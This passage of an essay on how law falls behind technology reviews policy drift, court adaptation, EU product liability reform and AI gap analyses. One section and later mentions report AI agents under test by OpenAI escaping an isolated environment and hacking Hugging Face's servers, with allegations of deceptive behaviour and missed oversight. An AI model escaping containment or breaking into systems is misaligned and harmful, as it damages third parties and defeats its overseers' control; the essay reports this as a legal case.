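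Hacker accepts that some drift is inadvertent, but says it becomes political when people know about the mismatch and someone blocks a fix. He expects drift where officials have little freedom to reinterpret a policy and where the political system makes new legislation difficult. He advises studying what a policy does to people as well as what its rules require, and treating a failed reform as an event that needs explaining.

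*The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2019) lists signs of drift: lawmakers had a realistic alternative and did not adopt it, the policy does not update automatically, its effects depend heavily on circumstances, and its opponents can block a revision. The 180-day email rule shows most of these signs. It does not adjust automatically, its effect depends on the price of storage, and the Senate did not pass a bill to replace it. It is less certain that anyone meant to preserve the gap, because a dispute over amendments can be a blocking tactic or an honest disagreement.

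Galvin and Hacker also study how people who lose from drift respond. Some form new groups, while others look for ways around the old policy, which remains in force and limits what they can build beside it. Drift eventually ended in major legislation in two of the four American cases, health care and welfare, but not in labour law or disability insurance. They chose the four for variety, so the even split is not evidence of how often drift ends. The process also depends on people noticing that they have lost something.

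### One rule, five faults

An invented rule shows how these theories differ. Suppose that in 1975 a country tried to prevent burglary by ordering that "a locksmith may copy a key only for a customer who hands over the original". At the time, copying a key took a special machine and some skill.

Fifty years later, a thief can photograph a key on a café table and print a copy at home, or order one from a company through an app. Landlords keep scans of their tenants' keys and claim a right to make copies. The app is updated every month, but parliament last looked at the rule 20 years ago. The police have twice asked for a new law, and the app companies have lobbied against it.

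| Theory | Fault in the key rule | What an official would check |
|---|---|---|
| Bennett Moses's four problems | The rule does not cover a thief with a printer, and nobody knows whether the app company is a "locksmith" | Whether the words and the purpose cover each new way to copy a key |
| Brownsword's disconnection | A court could treat the company as a locksmith, but landlords and tenants disagree about whose control of the key the rule should protect | Whether people still agree on what the rule is for |
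| Surden's cost-based protection | Nobody banned photographing keys, because a photograph used to be almost useless to a burglar | What has become cheap, and what its cost used to prevent |
| Marchant's pacing problem | The app changes every month, and parliament has not revised the rule in 20 years | Whether officials can revise the rule as fast as products change |
| Hacker's policy drift | The companies profit from the gap and have twice helped to keep it open | Who gains from the present rule, and who stopped the last attempt to change it |

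A rule can have all five faults at once, and fixing one may leave the others. If parliament replaced "locksmith" with "person", the rule would cover the thief's printer but not the photograph, and it would not settle the quarrel between landlords and tenants.

### Where the theories conflict

The sharpest practical disagreement is over where to search. Much of Bennett Moses's procedure requires an official to read through the statute book, which will not reveal a protection that no statute contains. Her second step could catch the photographed key, but only if somebody thinks of it. Surden's questions start from the technology and its costs, so they can reveal the loss of such protections, but they are of little use for a rule whose only defect is an ambiguous word.

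Bennett Moses and Brownsword both want judges to read rules by their purpose, but they have different concerns about how far judges should go. Bennett Moses opposes a proposal by the American scholar Guido Calabresi to let judges set aside outdated statutes, because statutes that have clearly lost their justification are too rare to warrant so much power. Brownsword worries that judges may settle a moral dispute while appearing only to interpret a word. Purposive reading can also be unfair. If a court unexpectedly decides that an app company is a locksmith, the company had no clear warning that the rule applied to it, which matters a great deal if the penalty is criminal.

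These legal scholars give too little attention to deliberate evasion. Bennett Moses sets it aside because inventors did not create railways or IVF to get around the law. That is true, but chemists altered drugs because a schedule named the old ones, and carmakers learned to do well in an emissions test. In such cases the rule shapes the new product. An official who revises the schedule or the test should expect people to adapt again, but none of Bennett Moses's seven steps involves predicting how.

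Marchant and Hacker differ most over what a remedy can achieve. If slowness is the problem, as in Marchant's account, lawmakers need better information and quicker procedures. But if someone profits from the gap between law and technology, as in Hacker's, a faster procedure may only help that person win sooner. The email rule supports Hacker, since Congress has had decades of information and has moved quickly on other subjects. The European drug system gives more support to Marchant, because governments there want to ban dangerous new drugs and still need months to do it.

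One of Marchant's remedies, giving laws an expiry date, also addresses Hacker's problem. If a law lapses unless legislators renew it, people who benefit from an outdated version can no longer keep it in place by doing nothing. The danger is that people who want no law at all get their way if legislators fail to act.

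## The case that existing law usually adapts, 1996–2026

Bennett Moses, Brownsword, Surden, Marchant and Hacker set out to explain why rules fail, so most of their examples are rules that failed. Many lawyers regard such cases as exceptions. They argue that courts can apply most old rules to new technology without new legislation, and that a special law for each invention usually makes things worse. The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, took a similar position on AI in 2025.

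### The law of the horse

In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), the federal appeals judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference on internet law that the subject should not exist. He compared it to a course on "the law of the horse". Courts have decided many cases about people who sell horses, race them or are kicked by them, but a student who read only those cases, he said, would learn little about contracts or injuries, and would understand even the horse cases less well than someone who had studied the general rules.

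Easterbrook also thought lawyers knew too little to write good rules for computers. He expected his own knowledge to be out of date in five years, if not five months. Courts had not yet settled how many articles a researcher could photocopy, even though photocopiers were far simpler than computers. He advised lawmakers to get general copyright law right and then apply it to computer networks.

He accepted that networks made copying cheaper and might tempt more people to break the law. He thought this called for more prosecutors, and that the law could stay the same. This is a good argument about copying, because copyright law already restricted it. It doesn't work for Surden's paper court files, because no law had restricted access to them, so prosecutors had nothing to enforce.

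Easterbrook did want some changes, such as clear property rights in internet addresses. At the time, anyone could register a politician's name, and clinton96.org led to a satire of the president's campaign. Congress passed a law against bad-faith registrations in 1999. Even one of his own examples therefore led to a statute about the internet, though the statute took its main idea from trademark law.

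The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that lawyers could learn something general from the internet. Software can permit or prevent conduct as effectively as a statute, and engineers can rewrite it without a legislature's approval.

### From *Olmstead* to *Katz*

In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011), the American law professor Orin Kerr offers evidence that judges adapt old rules. He starts from an imaginary "Year Zero" in which neither criminals nor police have any tools. Each new tool then shifts the balance between them. When technology makes evidence much easier for the police to get, the Supreme Court tends to tighten the rules on searches, and when it makes evidence harder to get, the Court tends to loosen them. Police therefore need a warrant to measure the heat of a home's walls with a thermal imager, but they can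 search a car without one.

The law can take a long time to adjust, as it did with the telephone. Roy Olmstead used the telephone to run a business smuggling whiskey from Canada to Seattle during Prohibition, and federal agents tapped his lines from poles on public streets. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that this was not a search. Chief Justice William Taft reasoned that the wires were no more part of Olmstead's house than the highways beside them. Justice Louis Brandeis argued in dissent that officials had to break into a house to get private papers when the Fourth Amendment was adopted, and that the amendment should also cover the subtler methods they had since acquired.

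In 1920 only about a third of American homes had a telephone. By the 1960s people used telephones for conversations they would once have held in person. Federal agents who suspected a man named Katz of placing illegal bets from a public phone booth recorded him with a microphone attached to the booth. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Court overruled *Olmstead* (1928) after 39 years and held that the agents had needed a warrant.

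In 1979 the Court held that police do not need a warrant to record the numbers a person dials. Kerr thinks the two rulings together restored the balance that existed before telephones, when police could watch a suspect walk to a meeting without a warrant but needed one to enter the room and listen.

Callers did have some protection during those 39 years. A 1934 statute prohibited intercepting a call and disclosing its contents, and in 1937 the Supreme Court barred federal prosecutors from using evidence from intercepted calls. But the Justice Department maintained that agents could listen as long as they kept what they heard within the government.

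### Waiting for a technology to settle

Kerr argues that courts should usually avoid ruling on a new technology until its uses are stable, because an early mistake is hard to undo. He suggests that the Supreme Court might have protected telephone calls well before 1967 if it had not ruled against protecting them in 1928. He also expects Congress to write more flexible protections if judges leave the subject alone.

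The email rule supports only part of this argument. Congress did protect stored email long before *Warshak*, but it never updated the 180-day limit.

An early ruling can also go out of date. When the Court required a warrant for thermal imagers in 2001, it limited the rule to technology "not in general public use". Within a decade, shops sold heat sensors for about $50, and Kerr was no longer sure that the police needed a warrant.

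Courts also depend on someone bringing a case, and American law gives defendants little reason to challenge an old ruling about searches. Under *Davis v. United States* (2011), a defendant who persuades a court to overturn such a ruling still cannot exclude evidence that police gathered while relying on it. Kerr warns that defendants may therefore stop challenging these rulings.

Christopher Slobogin, another law professor, objects in *An Original Take on Originalism* (2011) that most of Kerr's examples do not make a strong case for the theory. The examples also come only from disputes that reached a court, so they cannot show how often a new method of surveillance went unchallenged. Judges also have unusual freedom to adapt the Fourth Amendment because it bans "unreasonable" searches without listing them, whereas a judge could not add an eleventh poison to a law that lists ten.

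### The argument against tailored rules

Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) extends the case for existing law to injuries, fraud and defamation. He argues that people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, and then demand a special law. He says such laws can leave the legal system "both less adaptable and less coherent".

Laws tailored to a particular technology make the law less coherent by treating the same conduct differently depending on the tool. Section 230, a US statute of 1996, protects websites from many lawsuits over what their users write, while a newspaper that prints a reader's letter has no such protection. Tailored laws are also less adaptable because legislatures and agencies are slow to revise them. Legislators rely on large companies for technical advice, and the resulting rules can burden smaller rivals. After Mississippi required social media companies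 to check users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there.

Chatbots provide his best evidence that older law is enough. ChatGPT produced a false statement that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. American libel law requires that someone was at least careless in publishing a false and damaging statement, but not that a human wrote it. In 1983 a Georgia appeals court applied libel law to a telephone directory that had misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". By the same reasoning, an AI company could be liable for a careless design, or for continuing to publish a statement after learning that it was false.

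Dickinson's history of elevators is less convincing. Nineteenth-century courts held elevator owners to the ordinary duty of reasonable care, while legislatures added detailed statutes. New York banned women from operating elevators before 7 a.m., and Minnesota required licensed attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people. These rules look silly now, but other statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors. Dickinson gives no accident rates to show whether those requirements helped.

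One of his own cases shows a weakness in the general law. In 1895 Wisconsin's highest court rejected a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with the manufacturer. Steamboat boilers kept exploding even though passengers could sue negligent owners from the beginning.

Dickinson concedes that AI strains any law that depends on finding fault. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, nobody may be able to trace the crash to a particular mistake. Under existing law, a court could leave the victim with the loss, make the manufacturer pay without proof of fault, or presume the manufacturer was careless unless it proves otherwise. In 2013 a federal court let claims over sudden acceleration proceed against Toyota, although the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the exact software bug. But these options lead to opposite results,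 and until a court chooses one, neither side knows who will pay.

### Technology-neutral drafting as a policy

Technology-neutral drafting can give statutes some of the flexibility of judge-made law. Drawing on the legal economist Louis Kaplow, Dickinson explains that general standards take less work to write than precise rules, because lawmakers do not have to settle their content in advance, but more work to apply, because somebody must decide what they require in each case. Dickinson prefers standards where the facts change quickly.

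A standard can be too vague to follow. In 1995, Montana replaced its daytime speed limit for cars with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The state's supreme court struck the rule down in 1998 because drivers could not tell what speed was illegal. Technology-neutral wording doesn't prevent unforeseen disputes either. Congress tried not to favour any technology in the Copyright Act of 1976, but home video recorders and digital streaming still led to such disputes.

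Dickinson's main example of a bad technology law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at hackers who broke into sensitive systems. In 1996 Congress extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. The Act punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access", so an employee who broke company policy by checking personal email at work was arguably committing a crime.

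Lower courts disagreed about the phrase until the Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), 25 years after the extension. The Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for personal reasons had not broken the Act, because it does not cover people who misuse information they are entitled to obtain. Much of the trouble came from the Act's vague, broad wording, although Dickinson treats the Act as a warning against laws about particular technologies. The general standards he recommends also risk being vague and broad.

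Judges tend to read criminal laws narrowly so that people can know in advance what is a crime. This helps keep laws from covering too much conduct, as it did in *Van Buren*, but it also makes judges reluctant to stretch a criminal law to cover a new kind of harm. The chemical weapons treaty avoids that problem because its ban depends on what a chemical is intended for, but most criminal statutes have no such clause.

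### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. They had not been instructed to attack the company, which makes the anti-hacking law hard to use because it requires that someone intentionally gain access.

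California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the attack, as Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. He sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) invokes two general laws. One bans unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. The other, from 1872, lets officials act against a public nuisance, a condition that harms or endangers the community.

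Neither law requires the state to prove that anyone intended the attack. To win on nuisance, California must show that OpenAI helped create a substantial and unreasonable danger to the public. That may be difficult because the agents attacked one company. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices could also put critical infrastructure and institutions at risk.

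In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that the manufacturers had known of the hazard. The complaint here alleges that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively and deceptively, and that it left out or removed safeguards during testing.

The deception claim requires the state to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public. The state alleges that the company promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, then for weeks missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

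A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so the case had barely begun in early December 2026. The case already shows that an official can act within months under an 1872 law, but it is much less certain that the law covers the conduct. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that nuisance law did not extend to making and selling a legal product.

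Even if California wins, the trial court's order would bind only OpenAI, although OpenAI says the problem is common to the industry. The suit also came after the harm. Damages and court orders are a poor remedy for an accident that kills many people or costs more than the company can pay.

### Who wants out of existing law

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies want to be released from laws that already apply to them. She says they have asked Congress to stop states from enforcing their own laws, to create a federal agency that licenses large models, and to exempt them from the ban on collusion between competitors. She compares this with Section 230, which she blames for leading technology investors to expect immunity.

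Her description fits the first and third requests better than the second. A licence could add to a company's duties. It would release the company from existing duties only if Congress also blocked other claims.

Teachout, like Dickinson, trusts general law, but she wants much more government action. She would add safety laws and make it easier for injured people and whistleblowers to sue. She argues that investors avoid products likely to bring large damages, and that lawsuits made cars safer and forced drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed. Lawsuits deter companies only if they expect to lose, and the outcome is hard to predict while the main legal questions about AI remain undecided.

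She also wants many separate enforcers, so that companies cannot escape the law by winning over one agency. States have provided some of that enforcement. Boone reported that at least eight were already suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT when California filed its case.

### What a government would still have to monitor

A government that leaves adaptation to the courts needs some way to tell whether they are keeping up. Court records alone are not enough, because many harms never lead to a case. Officials would need to follow:

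- **Harm compared with lawsuits.** If reported incidents rise while claims do not, victims may be unaware of the harm or unable to prove who caused it. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it, so companies' own reports may also miss incidents.
- **Dissents and conflicting rulings.** Brandeis described the wiretapping problem 39 years before the Court fixed it, and lower courts openly disagreed about the anti-hacking law. Legislators can act on such warnings without waiting for a final ruling.
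- **Dismissals and settlements.** When a judge rejects a claim because no rule covers it, as in the 1895 elevator case, the decision can identify a gap precisely. A settlement may compensate the victim but leave the legal question open.
- **Exemptions.** Courts cannot apply a general duty to a company that the legislature has excused from it.
- **Falling costs.** When a cost that protected people disappears, as with the court files, victims may have no law to sue under.

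## Checking existing laws against AI, 2018–2026

Most of those signs appear only after AI has harmed someone. Officials can look for problems earlier with a gap analysis, which compares existing laws and regulators with a list of possible harms to see which ones they leave uncovered. Researchers and governments, including Australia's, have run several on AI since 2018. Some concluded that the law needs only modest changes, while the chair of a British parliamentary committee said that no country has an adequate approach. Much of the disagreement comes from the different ways people searched for gaps.

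### Fifty gaps in American law

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a researcher on AI governance, made an early attempt at a count. He searched 241 academic articles published up to February 2018 for places where AI had outgrown American regulation or soon would, and found 50. He sorted them with an adapted version of Bennett Moses's four categories and described the results in Brookings' *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*

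| Category | Gaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty: AI makes possible something that needs its own rule | 6 (12%) | Software that reads X-rays may keep learning from new patients, so the FDA can hardly test it in an ordinary clinical trial |
| Obsolescence: a rule loses its point or nobody can enforce it | 10 (20%) | California has required a 20 per cent insurance discount for safe drivers since 1988, but a discount cannot make a self-driving car more careful |
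| Targeting: a rule covers too much or too little | 13 (26%) | Colorado might hold a drunk passenger responsible when a fully self-driving car malfunctions and kills someone |
| Uncertainty: nobody knows how a rule applies | 21 (42%) | The Pentagon defined autonomous weapons in 2012. Scholars say it already owns some, and the government says it doesn't |

Gutierrez concluded that few of these problems, if any, called for an overhaul of government. He thought agencies could adapt existing policies even in the novel cases. A later change in the law covering his medical example gives this view some support. In December 2022 Congress let manufacturers submit a plan of future changes along with a device, so that they can update it within agreed limits without a new approval. This covers planned updates, but not software that changes in ways its maker didn't plan.

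Gutierrez's percentages cover only the gaps that academics had written about, which may differ a good deal from where the law fails. Each gap also counts once, so a pointless insurance discount counts as much as a dispute over weapons. The newest articles in the sample appeared more than four years before ChatGPT, so the count is weak evidence of how well American law works for chatbots or AI agents. Gutierrez warned that the results might differ for future uses of AI.

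Even if the laws need no overhaul, a gap that needs only a small amendment stays open until the amendment passes. Congress could fix the 180-day email rule by deleting a few words, but it has not done so in the 26 years it has known about the problem. Any of the 21 uncertain cases could also become a failure to protect if a court decides that the old statute does not cover the new machine.

### What European product law took for granted

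The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, examined a much narrower field in more depth. EU safety law requires manufacturers to sell only safe products, and liability law entitles people to compensation when a product hurts them anyway. Under the Product Liability Directive of 1985, a victim had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the producer had been careless.

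In April 2018 the Commission announced that it would check whether these laws suited AI. A group of outside experts reported on liability first, as SCL's *Liability for AI* (2019) noted at the time. Officials then took the features that set AI and internet-connected devices apart, such as autonomy, opacity and dependence on data, and compared each with the existing rules. The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) shows that the rules rested on several unstated assumptions:

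- That a product stays as its maker sold it. Manufacturers assessed risks before sale, but a product that learns or receives new software can become dangerous later. The 1985 directive excused a producer if the defect did not exist when the product went into circulation.
- That the danger comes from the object itself. Icelandic authorities had reported a children's smartwatch that was harmless to wear but so insecure that a stranger could use it to track or contact the child. EU safety law contained no general requirement to guard against such attacks.
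- That anyone can tell a product from a service. Software inside a car is part of the car, but lawyers disagreed about an app that a person downloads separately.
- That a victim can find out what went wrong. To prove a defect in an AI system, a victim may need expensive experts and data that only the company has.

The Commission nevertheless judged that existing law could "in principle" deal with AI. Most of the safety rules were technology-neutral, and the producer remained responsible for the finished product however many suppliers had contributed to it. On liability, the Commission worried mainly that people harmed by AI might have the same right to compensation as other victims but find it much harder to use.

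### The repaired directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), addresses each of these assumptions. Software now counts as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any business. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. Missing cybersecurity can also make a product defective.

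Suppose a robot lawnmower downloads an update from its manufacturer and then runs over its owner's foot. Under the old directive, the manufacturer could argue that the mower was safe when it left the factory. The new directive rules out that defence if the defect came from an update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the mower safe.

The owner can also prove her claim more easily. Once she presents enough evidence to make it plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant records. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the mower was defective. If it complies but the software is still too complex for her to prove the defect, she need only show that a defect is likely, and the court must then presume the defect. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

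A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for certain products. The defence could matter a great deal for AI systems that behave in ways their developers did not expect. The directive also covers only some kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, so someone whom an algorithm unfairly refused a job cannot claim compensation under it.

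The 2020 report also noted that many victims sue under national laws that require proof of fault, and that it is unclear how they could prove it when a machine acted by itself. The Commission proposed a second directive to ease the burden of proof but withdrew it in 2025. Rules on transparency and human oversight went into a separate law, the EU AI Act.

### How long the repair took

| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
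|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2018 | The Commission announces its review | |
| 19 February 2020 | It publishes the findings | 1 year 10 months |
| 28 September 2022 | It proposes a new directive | 2 years 7 months |
| 23 October 2024 | The EU's two lawmaking bodies sign it | 2 years 1 month |
| 9 December 2026 | The new rules start to apply | 2 years 2 months |

The decision lag is almost seven years if counted from the published findings, and more than eight and a half if counted from the announcement. About a quarter of the longer period came after the signing. The directive has been in force since December 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, but governments had two more years to write it into national law.

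Detection lag is harder to measure because software entered products gradually. The lag to the 2018 announcement would be ten years if counted from 2008, when Apple opened its App Store and made separately sold software an everyday purchase, or six if counted from 2012, when neural networks began to outperform older methods of recognising images. With either starting date, detection took roughly as long as repair, and no disaster sped up either process.

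The drafters also left a one-day gap between the old directive and the new one. The old directive covers products that reached the market before 9 December 2026, and the new one originally covered products that reach it after that date. Read literally, neither covered a product launched on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 changed the new directive's wording to "after 8 December", though the summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still uses the original wording.

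Products already on sale stay under the 1985 directive. A victim generally has ten years from a product's launch to bring a claim, so some people will depend on that directive until 2036.

### Britain looks several times

In March 2023 the British government decided not to write an AI law. It asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles, and promised "central functions" inside government that would monitor how well this worked, assess risks that affected several sectors and look for new ones. As planned, these functions would continually check for gaps in existing regulation.

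The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, tested the plan within months. For its July 2023 report *Regulating AI in the UK*, it commissioned the law firm AWO to carry out a legal stress test, in which experts judge how existing law would cope with a hypothetical scenario. AWO's lawyers examined imagined cases in which AI harmed someone and asked whether that person could in practice prevent the harm or get redress. They often found that the person could not, even where a law applied. The Institute also noted that large parts of the economy have no regulator, or only a partial one. In October 2025 it told a parliamentary inquiry that this was still true of recruitment, employment and much of the public sector, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights*.

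In July 2025 the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, published *AI and the Law*, a discussion paper on how legal concepts such as causation and intention apply when an AI system acts with little human direction. An AI system isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, and in some cases no human or company may be liable either. The paper raises the possibility of giving some systems legal personality but recommends no reforms.

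The Ada Lovelace Institute gave evidence to an inquiry by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament. The committee began the inquiry in July 2025 to learn how far existing law protects human rights from AI. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings with academics, campaigners, companies, regulators and the AI minister. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". The committee had heard of software that flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and of prisoner profiling that disproportionately affected ethnic minorities.

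In its press release *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee complains mainly about who carries the legal duties. British law mostly applies when somebody puts an AI system to use, so responsibility falls on the user, who is seldom in the best position to prevent harm. The committee also says that regulators cannot test a system before its release or block the release if they consider it too dangerous, and that the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, depends on developers' goodwill. The chair, Alex Sobel, said that "nowhere in the world" had an approach to AI that was fit for purpose.

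Sobel's remark goes well beyond the inquiry, which examined British law and did not assess other countries. The inquiry's report is also more favourable to EU law than his remark, suggesting that the EU AI Act could be a useful starting point for British duties on AI developers, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). The finding about Britain is better supported, but it relies on testimony, and people with complaints have more reason to testify than people whom the law has served well.

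The government disagreed. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued in February 2026 that existing duties and liability apply whatever technology someone uses (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). He may be right, but that does not answer the committee. Equality law applies to an employer's software, but a rejected applicant who never learns that software made the decision has little reason to invoke that law.

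A House of Lords committee drew the same distinction in March 2026 when it examined AI and copyright. According to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026), the committee found that the law was not outdated. Copyright owners struggled to enforce their existing rights because AI developers used protected works without a licence and disclosed little about it.

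In November a third group of legislators, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, examined the most advanced AI models and found a different set of gaps from the first two groups. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten, most of them missing powers or duties. For example, developers do not have to report dangerous incidents or give the government access to a new model, and officials cannot halt a deployment. The committee also wants controls on how companies train models and use them internally before customers have access.

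### Five sectors in the United States

In 2025, some members of Congress wanted to stop states from regulating AI, and supporters argued that existing consumer protection law already covered most of the risks. This gave American officials a political reason to want an analysis of the gaps in existing law. In *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?*, Babwah Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera (2025) tested the supporters' claim in housing, employment, insurance, lending and public information. For each area, they listed the legal protections, described how AI might affect consumers and judged whether the protections covered those effects.

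The claim that existing laws already cover AI held up best for employment discrimination. Federal law forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex, religion, disability or age, and it makes no exception for decisions made by software. It also covers hiring methods that unintentionally hurt a protected group. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the rule against unintentional discrimination as far as the law allows. Courts can still apply that rule, but federal officials have less reason to bring cases, an enforcement gap caused by policy rather than technology.

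Existing law also covers AI in lending fairly well. A lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit, and in 2023 the federal consumer finance regulator said that lenders using AI must still do so. Broad state laws against unfair practices probably apply as well, but they mostly let officials act after the harm has occurred, and they do not require lenders to audit their software in advance.

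Insurance law had the clearest gaps. Insurers may not use a customer's religion to set a price, but most states did not stop them from using other data that closely track religion. People could do this before AI, though not with thousands of data points at once. No state required insurers to tell customers that AI had set a price or reviewed a claim, and no law required them to test whether the AI's decisions were accurate.

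American law deliberately leaves most false information unregulated because the First Amendment protects a great deal of false speech. A federal judge blocked California's ban on election deepfakes in 2024 for that reason. An analyst would therefore be wrong to record every legal falsehood as a gap in the law.

### The steps of a gap analysis

The exercises differ mainly in where they start, and the starting point largely determines what they find.

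| Exercise | Starts from | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gutierrez | Academic articles | Problems that scholars debate | Problems nobody has studied |
| European Commission | Features of the technology | Assumptions behind many rules at once | Harms that don't come from products |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Imagined victims | Rights that people cannot use in practice | Cases nobody imagines |
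| Law Commission | Legal concepts | Doubts about who is liable | Regulators without money or staff |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Testimony | Harms that people have noticed | Victims who don't know AI was involved |
| Babwah Brennen and colleagues | Sectors of the economy | Differences between industries and states | Harms that belong to no sector |

An official could combine them into one procedure:

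1. Choose a harm and describe it narrowly, including who hurts whom and how.
2. Find the duty. Look for a law that forbids the conduct or obliges someone to prevent it, and work out what that law assumes.
3. Find who can enforce it. Check whether they have the power, staff and information to act, and whether they can act before the harm or only afterwards.
4. Follow one victim. Ask whether she would know what had happened, whom she could hold responsible, what she would have to prove and what it would cost her.
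5. Grade the gap, according to whether the law covers the harm and whether anyone can use it.

Rents set by software make a good trial. Many American landlords use programs that analyse competitors' data and recommend what to charge.

"Algorithmic pricing" has two meanings. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) uses it for companies charging each customer a different price, which can invade customers' privacy and cost them money. Here it means landlords who should compete following the same software, and the harm is that rents rise across a whole city. The Biden administration estimated that this cost tenants in affected homes an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023, which implies about 4.5 million homes. Others dispute that the software raises rents at all.

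The duty comes from the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US law against price-fixing, which forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. A court usually wants proof of an agreement, and the rule works well if price-fixers have to talk to each other. But two landlords who follow the same program may never have talked. A judge could treat their shared use of the program as an agreement, but Babwah Brennen and colleagues found that the legal standards were still developing.

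The Justice Department, state attorneys general and private citizens have all sued over rental software. The department's best-known target was RealPage, a large supplier. In November 2025, the department announced a settlement that limits RealPage's use of landlords' private data. The settlement may help tenants, but it does not set a precedent for what counts as an agreement.

A tenant whose rent goes up by $70 a month may get a letter from her landlord that doesn't mention the software used to set it. If she finds out, she must show that other landlords used the software too, that this amounted to an agreement, and that her rent would otherwise have been lower. She would need company records for the first two points and an economist for the third, all to recover $840 a year. Even though the law triples damages for price-fixing, she could not sensibly sue alone, so she depends on a class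 action or a public official.

So the law may well cover the harm, but nobody can be sure, and a victim can hardly use it without help. San Francisco, Philadelphia and Jersey City have responded with ordinances that ban or restrict rental software that relies on competitors' non-public data. A city enforcing such a rule can check what data the software uses without having to prove that landlords made an agreement. But software can coordinate rents without private data, and a program that learned to keep rents high from public listings could comply with the ordinance and do the same damage.

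Other harms from these reviews fall into other grades:

| Grade | Example | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| The law covers the harm and victims can use it | A US lender's AI refuses someone credit, and the lender must give specific reasons | None for now |
| The law covers the harm but victims struggle to use it | Developers train AI on British writers' work without a licence | Disclosure duties, easier rules of proof |
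| Nobody knows whether the law covers the harm | Landlords' software pushes up rents across a US city | A test case or a clearer statute |
| The law does not cover the harm | In most US states, an insurer's AI uses data that closely track religion | A new rule |

The second grade explains much of the disagreement over whether existing law is good enough. Gutierrez's categories describe rules and leave little room for a rule that fits AI perfectly but that no victim can use. The Commission and the British committees repeatedly found such rules. A minister who says the law applies to AI and a committee that says it does not protect people from AI can therefore both be right.

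Grading also requires judgement, so two lawyers may disagree about how hard a case is to prove. An official could have several people grade each harm independently and publish their disagreements. None of the reports on these exercises describes this step.

### Harms that nobody listed

An analyst who begins with a list of harms will find legal gaps only for the harms on that list. Curl and Rozenshtein sort AI harms into six groups, from misinformation to psychological damage. They say the list is incomplete, and they leave out copyright and the environmental cost of training AI. Babwah Brennen and colleagues exclude AI-designed weapons because they consider them outside consumer protection. These limits are sensible for a single study, but if every study excludes the same harms, gaps in the laws covering them will be missed.

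Most of these lists would not have covered the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. It happened during internal tests, so no customer had bought or used anything. Even in Europe, the new Product Liability Directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because it gives only natural persons a right to compensation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee included internal testing on its list, but it reported four months after the attack.

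A change to the law can still cover a harm that nobody listed if it corrects an assumption behind many rules. The Commission's 2020 report appeared before most people had used a chatbot, and its examples included fruit-picking robots and smartwatches. But lawmakers classed all commercial software as a product and counted medically recognised psychological injury as harm. A European who has had a breakdown because of a chatbot may therefore have a claim, although no court has yet ruled on one.

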